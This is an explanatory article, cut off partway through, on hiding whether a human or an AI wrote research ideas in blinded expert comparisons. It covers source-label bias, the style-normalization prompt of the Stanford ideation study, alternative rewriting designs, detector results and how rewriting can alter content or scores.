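# Hiding the source in blinded comparisons of human and AI research ideas: style normalization and the cues that remain

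## Blind comparison of human and AI research ideas

In a blind comparison of research ideas, experts rate proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI system came up with them. The AI system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to write in reply to instructions. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the part of computer science that deals with human language) write ideas and review a mixture of human and AI ones. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. Later experiments have kept this basic design, and some also ask reviewers about the source. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers also mark each text as a real paper, AI-generated or unclear.

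Blinding keeps raters from knowing whether a human or an AI system produced what they rate. The source of an idea is the human or AI system that came up with it, whoever worded the final text. For example, a researcher can think up an experiment and have a model write it up, or take an idea from a model and write it up themselves. Rewording an idea may not hide its source. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, built a detector for the origin of ideas and tested it on 50 short stories that people had written from AI-made outlines. It flagged 68% of the stories as AI, while Pangram 4, a commercial detector that relies on wording, flagged 8%.

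### Reasons to hide the source

The prestige of an author's institution has long swayed peer reviewers, and many conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity, to counter this. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) treat AI authorship as a similar source of bias, which they call "source identity bias". In their trial, authors edited abstracts drafted by either a human or a model, and expert reviewers who did not know the origin accepted or rejected the results. The reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether a human or a model had written the draft.

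Judgments can change when people see source labels. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared pairs of literary passages and picked the better match to a given style. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time when the same passages were correctly labeled. In *Human or machine?*, a study of translation, texts with an AI label also scored lower for quality, averaging 12.35 points out of 15, against 13.67 for texts with a human label.

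Labels do not always affect ratings, though. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 readers who saw an AI label with 391 who saw no source. They rated trustworthiness at 5.21 and 5.38 respectively, which is not a significant difference, and the gaps on the other four measures were smaller. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers papers that were identical except for the statement on AI use. There was no sign of a penalty when AI had only assisted the authors; the concern was with work in which AI acted more independently.

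None of these experiments had human experts rate research ideas, so they don't settle how large the effect would be in that setting, or even whether it would count against AI (a rater might expect a model to be inventive and rate its ideas higher). But a shift of seven or eight percentage points was enough to eliminate a preference for AI passages. Since someone planning a comparison of ideas can't know the size or direction of the effect in advance, hiding the source is worth the small effort it takes.

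### The idea, the write-up and the evaluation

Si and colleagues separate the idea itself, the write-up that communicates it, and the experts' evaluation of that write-up, all of which a single score combines. Reviewers see the idea only through the write-up, and each of the three components can distort a comparison in its own way.

Topic, presentation and reviewers' criteria can all affect the scores. If a model tends to propose AI safety projects and reviewers happen to find those dull, the scores reflect that difference in taste. A practised researcher may add examples and implementation details that signal good work, whatever the merit of the idea. Reviewers also interpret "novel" and "feasible" differently unless the review form defines them.

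A provenance cue is any feature of a text that makes one source more likely than the other. Surface cues are features of the layout, length, wording, names or references, which could change while the idea stays the same. Content cues are features of the idea itself, in its problem, method or experiment plan. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) report a blind review of one-page project plans in which reviewers took missing citations (a surface cue) and unrealistic timelines (a content cue) as signs of AI.

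Leakage occurs when cues about an idea's source reach the raters despite the blinding. A presentation effect is a change in a rating caused by how an idea is written up, whether or not the rater suspects its source. People easily confuse the two because the same tidy paragraph can produce both.

### Three routes from source to score

Suppose the AI proposals in some study get a higher average score than the human ones. The source can have affected the score in three ways:

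1. Through the quality of the idea. The AI ideas really are better by the reviewers' standards, and this is what the study set out to measure.
2. Through the write-up. The AI proposals are clearer, longer or more polished, and reviewers reward that without a thought about who wrote them.
3. Through the rater's belief about the source. Reviewers suspect an AI, rightly or wrongly, and mark the proposal up or down for it.

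If the three contributions simply add up, the gap between the two averages is

$$D = I + W + B$$

where *D* is the mean AI score minus the mean human score, *I* is the part due to the ideas, *W* the part due to the write-ups and *B* the part due to beliefs. Only *I* answers the question of who has the better ideas, and a study observes only *D*. The simple sum is probably too kind, too. Polish can raise a score directly and at the same time give the model away, so that *W* pushes up while *B* pulls down, and the gap looks small for bad reasons.

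Leakage of the source does not always bias the score, because a reviewer can recognize an AI proposal and still judge it fairly. For example, a reviewer might feel sure that a model wrote a proposal because it has five neatly named steps, then look up the related work, find two close papers, and give the same 5 for novelty that she would have given a colleague. Liu and colleagues may have observed this in practice. Their four human reviewers had to label each plan "human" or "AI" before scoring it, and they were right for 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Yet the average scores were nearly equal, at 3.51 out of 5 for AI and 3.52 for humans. The study covered only eight projects and the reviewers were among the paper's authors, so the result illustrates the possibility more than it establishes it. Equal averages could also hide a penalty on AI plans that were in fact somewhat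 better.

Presentation can affect a reviewer's score even if he never wonders about the source. He might give a 7 to a proposal with clean headings, a worked example for every step and no loose ends, but a 6 to the same idea in its inventor's hurried prose. Perfect blinding would not remove this difference, since he has no belief about the source. To reduce this risk, *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) held the method section of every idea to between 449 and 866 words before judging, on the grounds that longer write-ups otherwise score higher for their length.

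The two standard precautions have different aims. Blinding, in the sense of removing names and labels, targets *B*. Style normalization rewrites all write-ups in one style and format while trying to keep their content unchanged. It targets *W* by giving every proposal roughly the same polish, and it also targets *B* by removing surface cues from which a reviewer could guess the source. Neither precaution should alter *I*, so neither can remove content cues, because removing them would change the idea being evaluated.

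Varying the label separately from the text is a more direct way to measure *B*. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that when a comparison uses different human and AI works, a gap could come from beliefs about authorship, from the works, or from both. Its experiment randomly assigned a human label, an AI label or no label to two short AI-generated stories. *Man vs. machine* used blog posts about research and varied both the actual and the reported author. Such designs estimate the belief effect, whereas blinding only tries to reduce it. For research ideas, the main obstacle is that each extra label condition requires more hours from qualified reviewers.

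### The Stanford study

Si and colleagues recruited 104 experts, of whom 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them (24 did both). Almost all were students or researchers at universities, mostly PhD students, and they had to have at least one paper at a major AI venue. Each writer promised not to use AI tools and had ten days to produce one idea for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best-rated ideas.

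All the ideas concerned prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. This kept the projects cheap enough for other researchers to carry out later. The seven topics were bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Writers picked their own topic, and Si and colleagues generated an AI idea on the same topic for every human idea, so the mix of topics matched exactly.

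The AI side was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its version of June 2024. For each topic the agent retrieved related papers and then generated 4,000 short seed ideas, of which only about 200 were left after the removal of near-duplicates. It expanded these into full proposals, compared them in pairs and ranked them by their wins. This gave the study three conditions with 49 ideas each:

- human ideas
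- AI ideas, taken from the top of the agent's own ranking
- AI ideas with human reranking, for which the first author picked the best proposals from the agent's output by hand

The two AI conditions overlap, since 17 of the hand-picked ideas were also among the agent's own favourites.

The humans and the AI agent worked from the same instructions, example and template. The template called for a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. Each reviewer received two to seven anonymous proposals, including at least one from a human and one from the AI. Reviewers never received their own proposals, and Si and colleagues also avoided giving them proposals from their own institutions. The study collected 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10 on five measures and a written reason for each score. The review form defined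 the scores. For novelty, a 5 meant that the idea differed somewhat from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough.

These are the average scores when every review counts as one data point:

| Measure | Human | AI | AI, reranked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
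| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The novelty gap of 0.80 points between human and AI ideas is a little under half a standard deviation. The gap remained when Si and colleagues first averaged the reviews of each idea (4.86 for human ideas and 5.62 for AI ideas), and when they compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea (a mean difference of 0.94 across 70 reviewers). The comparison within reviewers addresses the concern that lenient reviewers happened to get more of the AI ideas. The results on other measures are less clear. Feasibility did not differ significantly in any of the three analyses, and AI ideas scored barely higher overall than human ideas unless a human selected which AI ideas to include.

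What the human ideas represent is debatable. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent could discard thousands of attempts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore describes the result as a comparison of two processes of generating and selecting ideas, which seems right. The result also comes from a 2024 model, so it provides little evidence of how a current one would score.

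The ratings are also noisy. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves rated the same ideas best and worst. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% in a consistency experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed 98 of the proposals and estimated the correlation between reviewers at about 0.415, with an interval from 0.113 to 0.605. This noise does not by itself favour human or AI ideas, but reviewers with little basis for a judgement may well rely more on how a proposal reads. For a firmer test, 43 participants in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) carried out some of the ideas.

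The proposals still differed in style after all these controls, because the template fixed the sections but not the prose. Human proposals averaged 902 words and the agent's 1,186, and Si and colleagues suspected that people would write in a more engaging and informal tone. *W* and *B* could therefore contribute to the 0.80 points. To address this, they had a language model rewrite every proposal into one style before the reviewers saw it, and ran a small test of whether expert judges could still tell the sources apart.

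## How texts are rewritten into a common style

A normalizer consists of a language model and a prompt, and the prompt largely determines which cues to a text's source the reviewers still see. Si and colleagues published their full prompt, so readers can check which cues each rule removes and which it leaves in.

The shared template made the proposals fairly uniform even before normalization. Si and colleagues drew inspiration for it from grant application guidelines, and it sets detailed requirements. For example, the test cases must include one in which an existing method fails and one in which the new method succeeds, each with the full prompt and expected output. Such requirements even out the level of detail, which a normalizer could not do later without inventing content. The shared example was a hand-written summary of an existing paper on Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a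 language model drafts an answer, generates questions to check it, and then corrects the draft.

### The Stanford prompt

The prompt presents every text as a student's research idea, whether a human or an AI wrote it, and includes a template idea alongside it. The model must edit the student's idea to match the template's format. Most of the other instructions allow or forbid specific kinds of edits.

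The model may change wording, punctuation, capitalization, line breaks and bullet points, and it must replace informal phrases with vocabulary that matches the template. These changes remove small typing habits and tone, which is probably the easiest cue to spot. For example, a human writer's "this is super hacky but it works" might become "this heuristic performs well in practice". The writer's choice of what to discuss remains. If a researcher spends three sentences complaining about one baseline, the rewrite makes the complaint polite but keeps its length.

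This rule probably changes the human proposals more than the agent's, since the humans probably wrote less formally. Because a model does the rewording, every text also picks up some of the model's phrasing. This doesn't harm the blinding as long as it happens to both human and agent proposals.

Under the layout rules, the title has no number, the other six sections are numbered 1 to 6, and an empty line follows each section. Sub-points are indented with tabs, and every bullet starts on a new line. The fallback plan becomes a single paragraph even if the writer supplied a list. One instruction deals with leftover line-break codes, which can appear when a program passes text along without converting them and would immediately suggest a machine source. Once these rules are applied, heading styles and indentation should no longer distinguish human ideas from AI ones.

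The proposed method section is an exception. The model must avoid big changes there and keep the original format, whether that is a paragraph, a list, or a mixture. This is probably because a clumsy edit would do the most damage in this section. But if one source tends to write its methods as labelled steps and the other as running prose, that difference remains as a cue to the source in the section reviewers have most reason to read closely.

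The model keeps citations that name an author but removes those that are only a number in brackets, rephrasing the sentence so that it still reads well. The template has no section for references, so a bare number would refer to nothing. It could also suggest that someone pasted the sentence from a manuscript. The citations that remain may still give clues to the source, such as how many there are, how recent they are and whether the cited papers exist. The rule can also create a new difference between texts. If two writers cite the same four papers, one by number and one by name, the first will seem to have ignored the literature after the rewriting.

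Many of the rules protect the content. The model may not drop any section, test case, clarification in brackets or mention of a data source. The prompt names two data sources, Chatbot Arena and WildChat, perhaps because an earlier version of the normalizer had dropped them. The model also may not rename methods, datasets or models. These rules preserve several cues to a proposal's source, most clearly coined names. The agent's short seed ideas included "Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing", "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition", and if a full proposal had such a name, reviewers would see it unchanged. Differences in length also remain. The prompt sets no word limit and bans the removal of details, so the model cannot shorten the agent's proposals to the length of the human ones without breaking these rules.

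The last rule concerns the language models that a proposal plans to use in its experiments. Any version of Claude becomes Claude-3.5, and any version of LLaMA (Meta's family of models) becomes LLaMA-3. Older versions could hint at an AI source, because an AI agent that has learned from older papers may plan experiments with the models in those papers, while a researcher in the summer of 2024 would probably pick newer ones. The rule covers only these two families, so a proposal that copied text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from the shared example would keep it.

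The version rule technically breaks the ban on renaming models, and it is the only rule that deliberately alters the research plan. The change is small, since a prompting method planned for LLaMA-2 is essentially the same idea with LLaMA-3. Still, it shows that style and content are not cleanly separable in practice, because hiding the source required changing a minor part of the experiment. Afterwards, the first author compared each human proposal with its original to make sure nothing was missing.

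### Designs that discard less or more

The Stanford prompt produces a light edit that should keep everything in the original proposal. Other studies only clean up finished papers, or keep little more than a list of points. The designs below are ordered roughly by how much of the original wording they keep, from most to least.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to score 20 anonymized manuscripts in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, some from an AI system and some from human researchers. All the manuscripts dealt with classifying photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes, to reduce differences in subject. The human papers came from three conferences on medical imaging and biomedical computing. A careful study would have to remove the conference template, fonts and page layout from published papers like these, as well as the authors' names, because the formatting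 also shows that a paper has been published. Removing these cues would leave the wording unchanged.

The AI manuscripts in that study underwent a kind of styling during writing. The system of Wu and colleagues borrows overall structure from related papers, and one component counters AI text's tendency to dwell on procedure and brings the style closer to what is usual for the task. The human and AI manuscripts can therefore both end up looking like ordinary papers, though through different processes.

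Processing human and AI texts differently risks revealing their source. If a study extracts and re-typesets only the human papers, a badly spaced equation or a missing page header could become a sign of human authorship. Si and colleagues avoid this problem by sending all proposals through the same normalizer, so any damage it causes can occur in both human and AI texts. However, keeping the original prose makes more sense for finished papers than for ideas, because clear writing is part of what makes a good paper, while researchers comparing ideas would rather not measure it.

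*ResearchStudio-Idea* controls the length of the text as well as its style. Every idea must have a Title, a Motivation of 259 to 330 words and a Method of 449 to 866 words. These ranges match the lengths in papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The format has no separate sections for test cases or a fallback plan, so those parts of a proposal written to the Stanford template would have to go into the Method or be cut.

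Together, the word ranges allow a total of 708 to 1,196 words. The average human and AI proposals in the Stanford study, at 902 and 1,186 words, would both fit within that total, so the ranges rule out extreme differences in length but could leave a gap as large as the one between those averages. Removing length as a cue would require a much narrower target, which would mean more cutting or padding during normalization.

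Every Method must also contain equations, with an explanation of each, so that judges don't reward a text for looking technical. This rule hides a difference by requiring the same feature in every text, whereas the Stanford prompt edits what is already there. That could be a problem for human ideas. Suppose a researcher describes a new prompt in plain words and has no equation in mind. If the normalizer writes one for her, it commits her to a precise version of the idea that she never proposed, and a judge may then find fault with that version.

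In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, the researchers removed the "author-decision" notes that IdeaSpark, the ideation system under test, adds where a design choice is still open. None of its competitors add such notes, so they identify the system, and they can also affect its score. In a small pilot on five topics, leaving the notes in lowered IdeaSpark's ranking by about one place. The researchers also gave the files neutral names, since a file name can reveal the source as easily as a phrase can, and shuffled the order of the ideas for each topic and each round of judging.

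However, all four sources in this comparison were AI systems, and so were the judges. The rules have therefore never been tested on a researcher's hurried 400-word note, which would need about 300 more words to reach the minimum. The rules also could not hide everything about the AI systems. GPT-5.5 without extra tools proposed nearly the same generic method for every topic, and the judges noted this in their written reasons.

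*IdeaTaste* reduces a document to five fields: contribution type, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. A language model fills them in from the abstract alone. The problem and the motivation get one or two sentences each, the approach two to four, and the research plan up to six. If the plan is too long, the model first drops the full lists of baselines and metrics and keeps the connection between each claim and its evidence.

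Two bans apply to all the fields. The first covers names that a paper coins for its own work, so "We propose FooBar" becomes "the proposed framework". It applies to systems, metrics and concepts, even if the new term looks like ordinary technical vocabulary. This removes the cue that the Stanford prompt preserves. Names of earlier methods and of other people's models and datasets stay, so readers can still see which baselines a text uses.

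The ban on results covers accuracies, speedups and similar outcomes, but numbers that describe the set-up, such as the size of a dataset, may stay. *IdeaTaste* compares papers published in 2026 with proposals from AI agents that have only searched the literature and written. Only the papers have experimental results to report, so a single accuracy figure could reveal the source.

The extracting model must not improve a weak abstract. When the abstract contains nothing for a field, the model writes "None" and may not guess from the title or the other fields. This rule is a sensible way to keep normalization from repairing bad ideas, but it could introduce a cue of its own. The AI agents had instructions to summarize their whole proposal in the abstract, and human authors follow no such rule. If human abstracts leave out the research plan more often, an empty field will point to a human author.

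*IdeaTaste* used these five fields so that a language model could compare two ideas field by field without names or results affecting the comparison. The fields did not blind the human reviewers, who also saw the title and abstract and could read any coined names or results in them. To use this method for blinding, a study would have to withhold the title and abstract.

Rajendhran and colleagues go furthest in removing the original wording. They turn each document into an outline, where each item gives a passage's role in the text and briefly describes its content. For instance, one newspaper opinion piece becomes a list of 17 items, starting with an account of an event and then an evaluation of how the market reacted.

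Building the outlines takes three steps:

1. A language model proposes a set of roles for each of eight formats, since a short story and an opinion piece are built differently. The model then tries the roles out on 200 documents per format and adds new ones where needed. Rajendhran and colleagues merge duplicates and prune the set, which leaves 42 roles for nonfiction, for example.
2. Other models read each document along with the roles for its format and write the outline, keeping the ideas in their original order.
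3. A model paraphrases the outline, because the extracted descriptions can still copy phrases from the document.

The commercial detector Pangram 4 classed 8.5% of the outline text from human documents as human before the paraphrasing and 0.3% after it. Extraction had therefore already removed most of the recognizably human phrasing, and the paraphrasing removed nearly all of the rest. The rewriting moved all the texts toward the way a model writes, rather than toward a midpoint between human and AI styles.

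Rajendhran and colleagues made the outlines to train a detector, and had no raters to blind. They wanted to remove the original wording so that the detector would have to learn from the ideas. For the same reason, they paraphrased only the training outlines, and the finished detector reads unparaphrased ones. It can still separate AI ideas from human ones fairly well, so even this much rewriting must leave many content cues in place.

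### One proposal in three versions

The example below shows what the main approaches do to the same text. The proposal, its citation and its result are invented. The proposal is to improve calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions, and the 4 in brackets is a citation.

> Doubt-First Prompting (DFP). LLMs are way too sure of themselves on medical questions, which drove me nuts when I built a triage bot for our clinic. Doe et al. (2023) sample lots of answers and take a vote, but that gets pricey (4). DFP asks the model for two reasons its answer could be wrong, then for a confidence score. We'll compare its calibration with plain prompting on 300 MedQA questions (US exam only), using LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. A quick pilot cut the error by 12%.

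Light editing under the Stanford rules might give the following text, leaving out the section headings to save space:

> Doubt-First Prompting (DFP). Large language models are overconfident on medical questions, which frustrated us when we were developing a triage bot for our clinic. Doe et al. (2023) sample many answers and take a vote, but this is expensive. DFP asks the model for two reasons why its answer could be wrong, then for a confidence score. We will compare its calibration with that of plain prompting on 300 MedQA questions (US exam only), using LLaMA-3 and GPT-4. In a brief pilot, DFP reduced the error by 12%.

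The rewritten text sounds like a paper and no longer has the numbered citation, but its content is almost exactly the same. It still includes the clinic and the slightly odd remark about frustration, because the model is not allowed to drop details.

Field extraction in the manner of *IdeaTaste*, treating the proposal as an abstract, could produce this:

- Contribution type: method
- Problem: Language models are overconfident on medical questions.
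- Motivation: Sampling many answers and taking a vote is expensive.
- Proposed approach: A prompt asks the model for two reasons why its answer could be wrong, then for a confidence score.
- Research plan: Compare the calibration of the proposed prompt with that of plain prompting on 300 MedQA questions (US exam only), using LLaMA-2 and GPT-4.

The two bans cover the coined name and the pilot result. The clinic doesn't clearly fit any of the five fields, although another run might keep the triage bot under the motivation. LLaMA-2 stays because these rules don't replace old models with newer ones, so the heavier method hides less than the light one in this one respect.

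A paraphrased outline might look like this, with role names that are also invented:

1. Problem claim: Models express more certainty about medicine than they should.
2. Personal experience: The author ran into this fault while making a clinic's triage tool.
3. Appraisal of earlier work: Polling repeated answers, as Doe et al. do, costs too much.
4. Proposed solution: Before rating its certainty, the model has to raise two objections to its answer.
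5. Test plan: Calibration on 300 US exam items from MedQA, for LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, with an ordinary prompt for comparison.
6. Early evidence: A small trial lowered the error by 12%.

The rewriting kept most of the facts but almost none of the original wording. The table shows what happened to each cue in these three versions.

| Cue in the original | Light editing | Field extraction | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
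| Informal tone | removed | removed | removed |
| Coined name | kept | removed | removed |
| Numbered citation | removed | removed | removed |
| Citation by name | kept | removed | kept |
| Old model version | updated | kept | kept |
| Pilot result | kept | removed | kept |
| Story about the clinic | kept | removed | kept |
| Order of the points | kept | replaced by fixed fields | kept |
| Asking for doubts before confidence | kept | kept | kept |

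Some of these entries could easily differ in another run, and a paraphrasing model might well keep "Doubt-First Prompting" as a convenient label. The more dependable pattern is that the outline discards the most wording and the fields discard the most content. Neither is simply stronger than the other, so researchers should choose a method according to the cues they are worried about. If they are comparing finished papers with proposals, they have to remove the results, which paraphrasing alone won't do.

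The story about the clinic is the most awkward cue in the example. It is probably the strongest sign of a human author in the text, although a model could make up a clinic. The idea would be the same without the story, so it counts as a surface cue. But rules about tone and layout don't remove it, and the Stanford rules protect it. A normalizer could remove it only if allowed to drop details that seem unimportant, and then it could also drop details that matter.

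The request for doubts before confidence is a content cue, so it survives every version.

The main reason to prefer a light edit is that outlining removes details reviewers need to judge feasibility. The Stanford form asked them whether a typical PhD student in computer science could carry out the project within one to two months. To answer that, a reviewer needs the individual steps, the sample prompts and the test cases, although these also leave the most room for cues to the source. Cost is a lesser concern. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $66,400 on a corpus of a million outlined documents, or roughly 7 cents each, so outlining the 147 entries in the Stanford study's three conditions would cost very little.

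## What rewriting changes in the ideas and in their scores

Rewriting a proposal can damage its idea, and it can damage ideas from one source more than ideas from the other. Fidelity means that rewriting preserves an idea's content, and symmetry means that it alters human and AI ideas equally.

A normalizer can preserve the content of ideas (fidelity) without affecting human and AI ideas equally (symmetry), and vice versa. Suppose it deletes the sample size from every proposal. Reviewers then find all the plans vaguer, and feasibility scores fall by about the same amount for human and AI ideas, so the change is symmetric even though content was lost. If the normalizer instead keeps every fact but untangles confusing sentences, most of which happen to be in the human proposals, it makes mainly the human ideas easier to follow.

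Let $d_H$ and $d_A$ be the average changes in the scores of human and AI ideas that come from content the normalizer lost, added or garbled. If *D* is the gap that reviewers would have reported after a perfect rewriting, the gap they actually report is

$$D' = D + d_A - d_H$$

Fidelity keeps both changes close to zero, and symmetry makes them cancel. But symmetry alone doesn't always preserve the gap. A normalizer that cut every proposal to one sentence would treat both sources alike, yet *D* would shrink because reviewers would have almost nothing left to distinguish the ideas.

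Symmetric rewriting should affect the content of human and AI texts equally. The amount of rewording may differ, because texts that start further from the common style have to change more.

### Checks on the Stanford proposals

The first author of the Stanford study checked the rewritten human proposals against their originals, but Si and colleagues describe no such check for the AI ideas. The first author also read the agent's proposals to pick the best ones for the reranked condition, but that did not require comparing them with their earlier versions.

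The one-sided check answers the most obvious objection, that rewriting made the human ideas worse and so caused the AI ideas to win. Ruling this out mattered because the first author had expected the AI ideas to do better (his two co-authors expected no difference). The AI side, which was not checked, also matters, because $d_A$ affects the gap as much as $d_H$ does.

Losing detail can raise a novelty score as well as lower it, so the content that the AI ideas lost may have contributed to their lead in novelty. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, GPT-5.5 without extra tools got the highest average for novelty, 3.73 out of 5 against 2.92 for IdeaSpark, but came last for quality on every topic. Its proposals were so generic that the automated search for earlier work found nothing precise to match them with.

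Reviewers in the Stanford study often complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation. One asked how to compute the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation". If the normalizer deleted implementation details, it could have raised the AI ideas' novelty scores and lowered their feasibility scores, which is roughly the pattern in the published averages.

This probably didn't happen. The prompt forbids dropping details, the human proposals passed their check, and an agent that expands short seed ideas could easily write vague proposals before any rewriting. Still, the study had only 81 distinct AI proposals, so checking them too would have taken little work.

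For a rough idea of how often a rewriting goes wrong, there is a human check in Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite research ideas from published papers in several styles, and two annotators compared the versions. Simple paraphrases preserved the scientific substance in 97.5% of cases, and versions stripped of rhetoric did so in 95%. For the most exaggerated style the figure was 87.5%. (The text gives the sample as 320 pairs and the accompanying table lists 240, but the overall rates are nearly the same, at 93.1% and 92.5%.)

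If the Stanford normalizer failed as often as the two plainer styles, it would have damaged one or two of the 49 human proposals and two to four of the AI ones. That is too few to explain the novelty gap of 0.80. Even if two proposals in a condition each gained three points, that condition's average would rise by only about 0.12.

### Drift towards AI prose

When a language model rewords a text, it favors the same phrasing as when it writes from scratch. Instructions can move its output towards a template, but wherever the template leaves a choice open, the model defaults to its most probable phrasing. Rewriting therefore makes human prose more like AI prose. Text written by a model changes less because it already resembles the rewritten version.

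Even minor edits by a language model can make human writing look AI-generated to a detector. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this on human essays that a model had edited. Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of the essays as AI after minor corrections and 94.3% after a full rewrite meant to preserve the content. IdeaLens, their own detector for the origin of ideas, flagged 0.5% and 2.6% of the same two groups. The editing made the wording look like a model's, but the ideas still looked human, at least to IdeaLens.

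Rajendhran and colleagues used Pangram 4 to score 500 human and 500 AI documents in three forms, including the outlines described earlier. The table shows the average probability of AI authorship, in which text that Pangram classes as AI-assisted counts half.

| Form of the text | Human documents | AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 68.3% |
| Extracted outline | 59.1% | 92.3% |
| Paraphrased outline | 84.8% | 98.1% |

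The AI documents start at only 68.3% because the labels came from an earlier version of Pangram, and version 4 often classifies documents differently. From the first row to the last, the human documents rise by about 84 points and the AI documents by about 30. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since the AI documents started closer to 100%. The detector is also meant for ordinary prose rather than outlines, so some of the jump at extraction may come from the list format.

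The paraphrasing step on its own shows that a model can preserve the meaning of two sets of outlines equally well while rewording one more than the other. Measured by similarity in meaning before and after paraphrasing, the model preserved the human and AI outlines equally well (0.93 for both), but the detector's reading rose by 26 points for the human outlines and by 6 for the AI ones.

Rewriting human ideas in prose that sounds like AI mostly helps blinding, because both sets of ideas need a common style. But reviewers never see a human idea in human prose, so the study compares how the two sets fare when both sound like AI. A researcher whose own writing would have made her idea more convincing loses that advantage. Rewriting may also lower her idea's score if reviewers mark down text that sounds like AI, a penalty that would otherwise have affected only the AI ideas.

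Having people rewrite everything would reverse the drift, but people tend to add content. Of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI-made outlines, IdeaLens classified the ideas in 16 as human. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the writers of those 16 had generally followed the outline and then added new events or details about the story's world. A researcher who writes up an AI's idea may do the same, perhaps by adding a control condition that anyone in her lab would have included. This would improve the proposal, but the idea would no longer be only the AI's.

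### What a similarity score can miss

The figure of 0.93 is a cosine similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If *u* and *v* are the lists for two texts, treated as vectors, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two vectors that point the same way score 1. For comparison, an outline and the paraphrase of an unrelated outline scored 0.39 on average. Within the outlines, 99.2% of items were closer to their own paraphrase than to that of any other item in the same outline.

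These results show that each paraphrase was still about the same thing as its original, but not that it kept every important detail. An embedding summarizes a whole text, so a small change that ruins an idea may barely change the embedding.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the embedding of an outline were simply the average of the embeddings of its *n* items, each of length 1, and that any two items had a similarity of *ρ*. If the rewriting replaced one item with a completely different one on the same subject, the similarity between the old and new outlines would be

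$$1 - \frac{1-\rho}{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

A typical outline of an academic text has 16 items, and the measured similarity between different items of the same outline was about 0.44. With these values, if a text's embedding were the average of its items' embeddings, replacing one item with another would leave the text's similarity to the original at 0.995. Real embeddings are not simple averages, but such a swap should still change the score very little. A normalizer could replace a whole step of the method and lower the similarity by only 0.005, while harmless paraphrasing lowers it by 0.07.

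Smaller changes can be just as serious. A rewrite of the invented Doubt-First Prompting proposal might say that the method "asks for a confidence score and two reasons for doubt". This keeps nearly all the words but loses the central idea, which is to ask for the reasons for doubt before the score.

Paraphrasing also blurred some economic terms in the example that Rajendhran and colleagues print in full, an opinion piece about US government bonds. The paraphrase keeps all the figures on debt, inflation and unemployment, but it turns "prolonged financial repression" into "extended periods of capital restriction". Economists use "financial repression" for policies that hold interest rates down so that savers in effect help to pay the government's debts, whereas "capital restriction" suggests limits on moving money. The paraphrase also turns "backdoor monetary easing" into "a covert form of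 economic stimulation", which could equally mean a tax cut. Such blurring matters little for training a detector, but a reviewer who knows the field might take vaguer terms in a research proposal as a sign that the author does not know it.

*Mind the Style Gap*, by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, evaluated many similarity metrics for rewriting tasks and found that tests on existing datasets give the wrong impression of which ones are suitable for measuring whether a rewrite keeps the original content.

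Checking by hand is slower but more direct. A checker could list the steps, numbers, datasets and conditions in the original, mark each as kept, changed or lost in the new version, and then look for anything the new version added. The checker should do this for both human and AI ideas without knowing which is which.

### Scores for the same idea in different write-ups

Rewriting can also change scores even when the content stays the same. An experiment can measure this presentation effect only if it holds the idea fixed and varies the write-up.

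Ji and colleagues did this on a large scale with SciStyleBench, a benchmark of 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the style, for example by adding a grand vision, overconfident claims or emphasis on novelty. Others change the substance by removing the support for the idea, introducing a logical flaw or adding real information. A few change both, such as an empty idea in visionary language.

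Language models then scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Ji and colleagues summarize the scores in three measures:

- The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled version and the score of a neutral paraphrase. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the version with better substance a strictly higher score. Higher is better.
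- The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the same share for pairs in which the better idea has a plain write-up and the worse one has a persuasive write-up. Higher is better.

(The published formula for the SBI also subtracts the score of a plain version from both terms, but this cancels out.)

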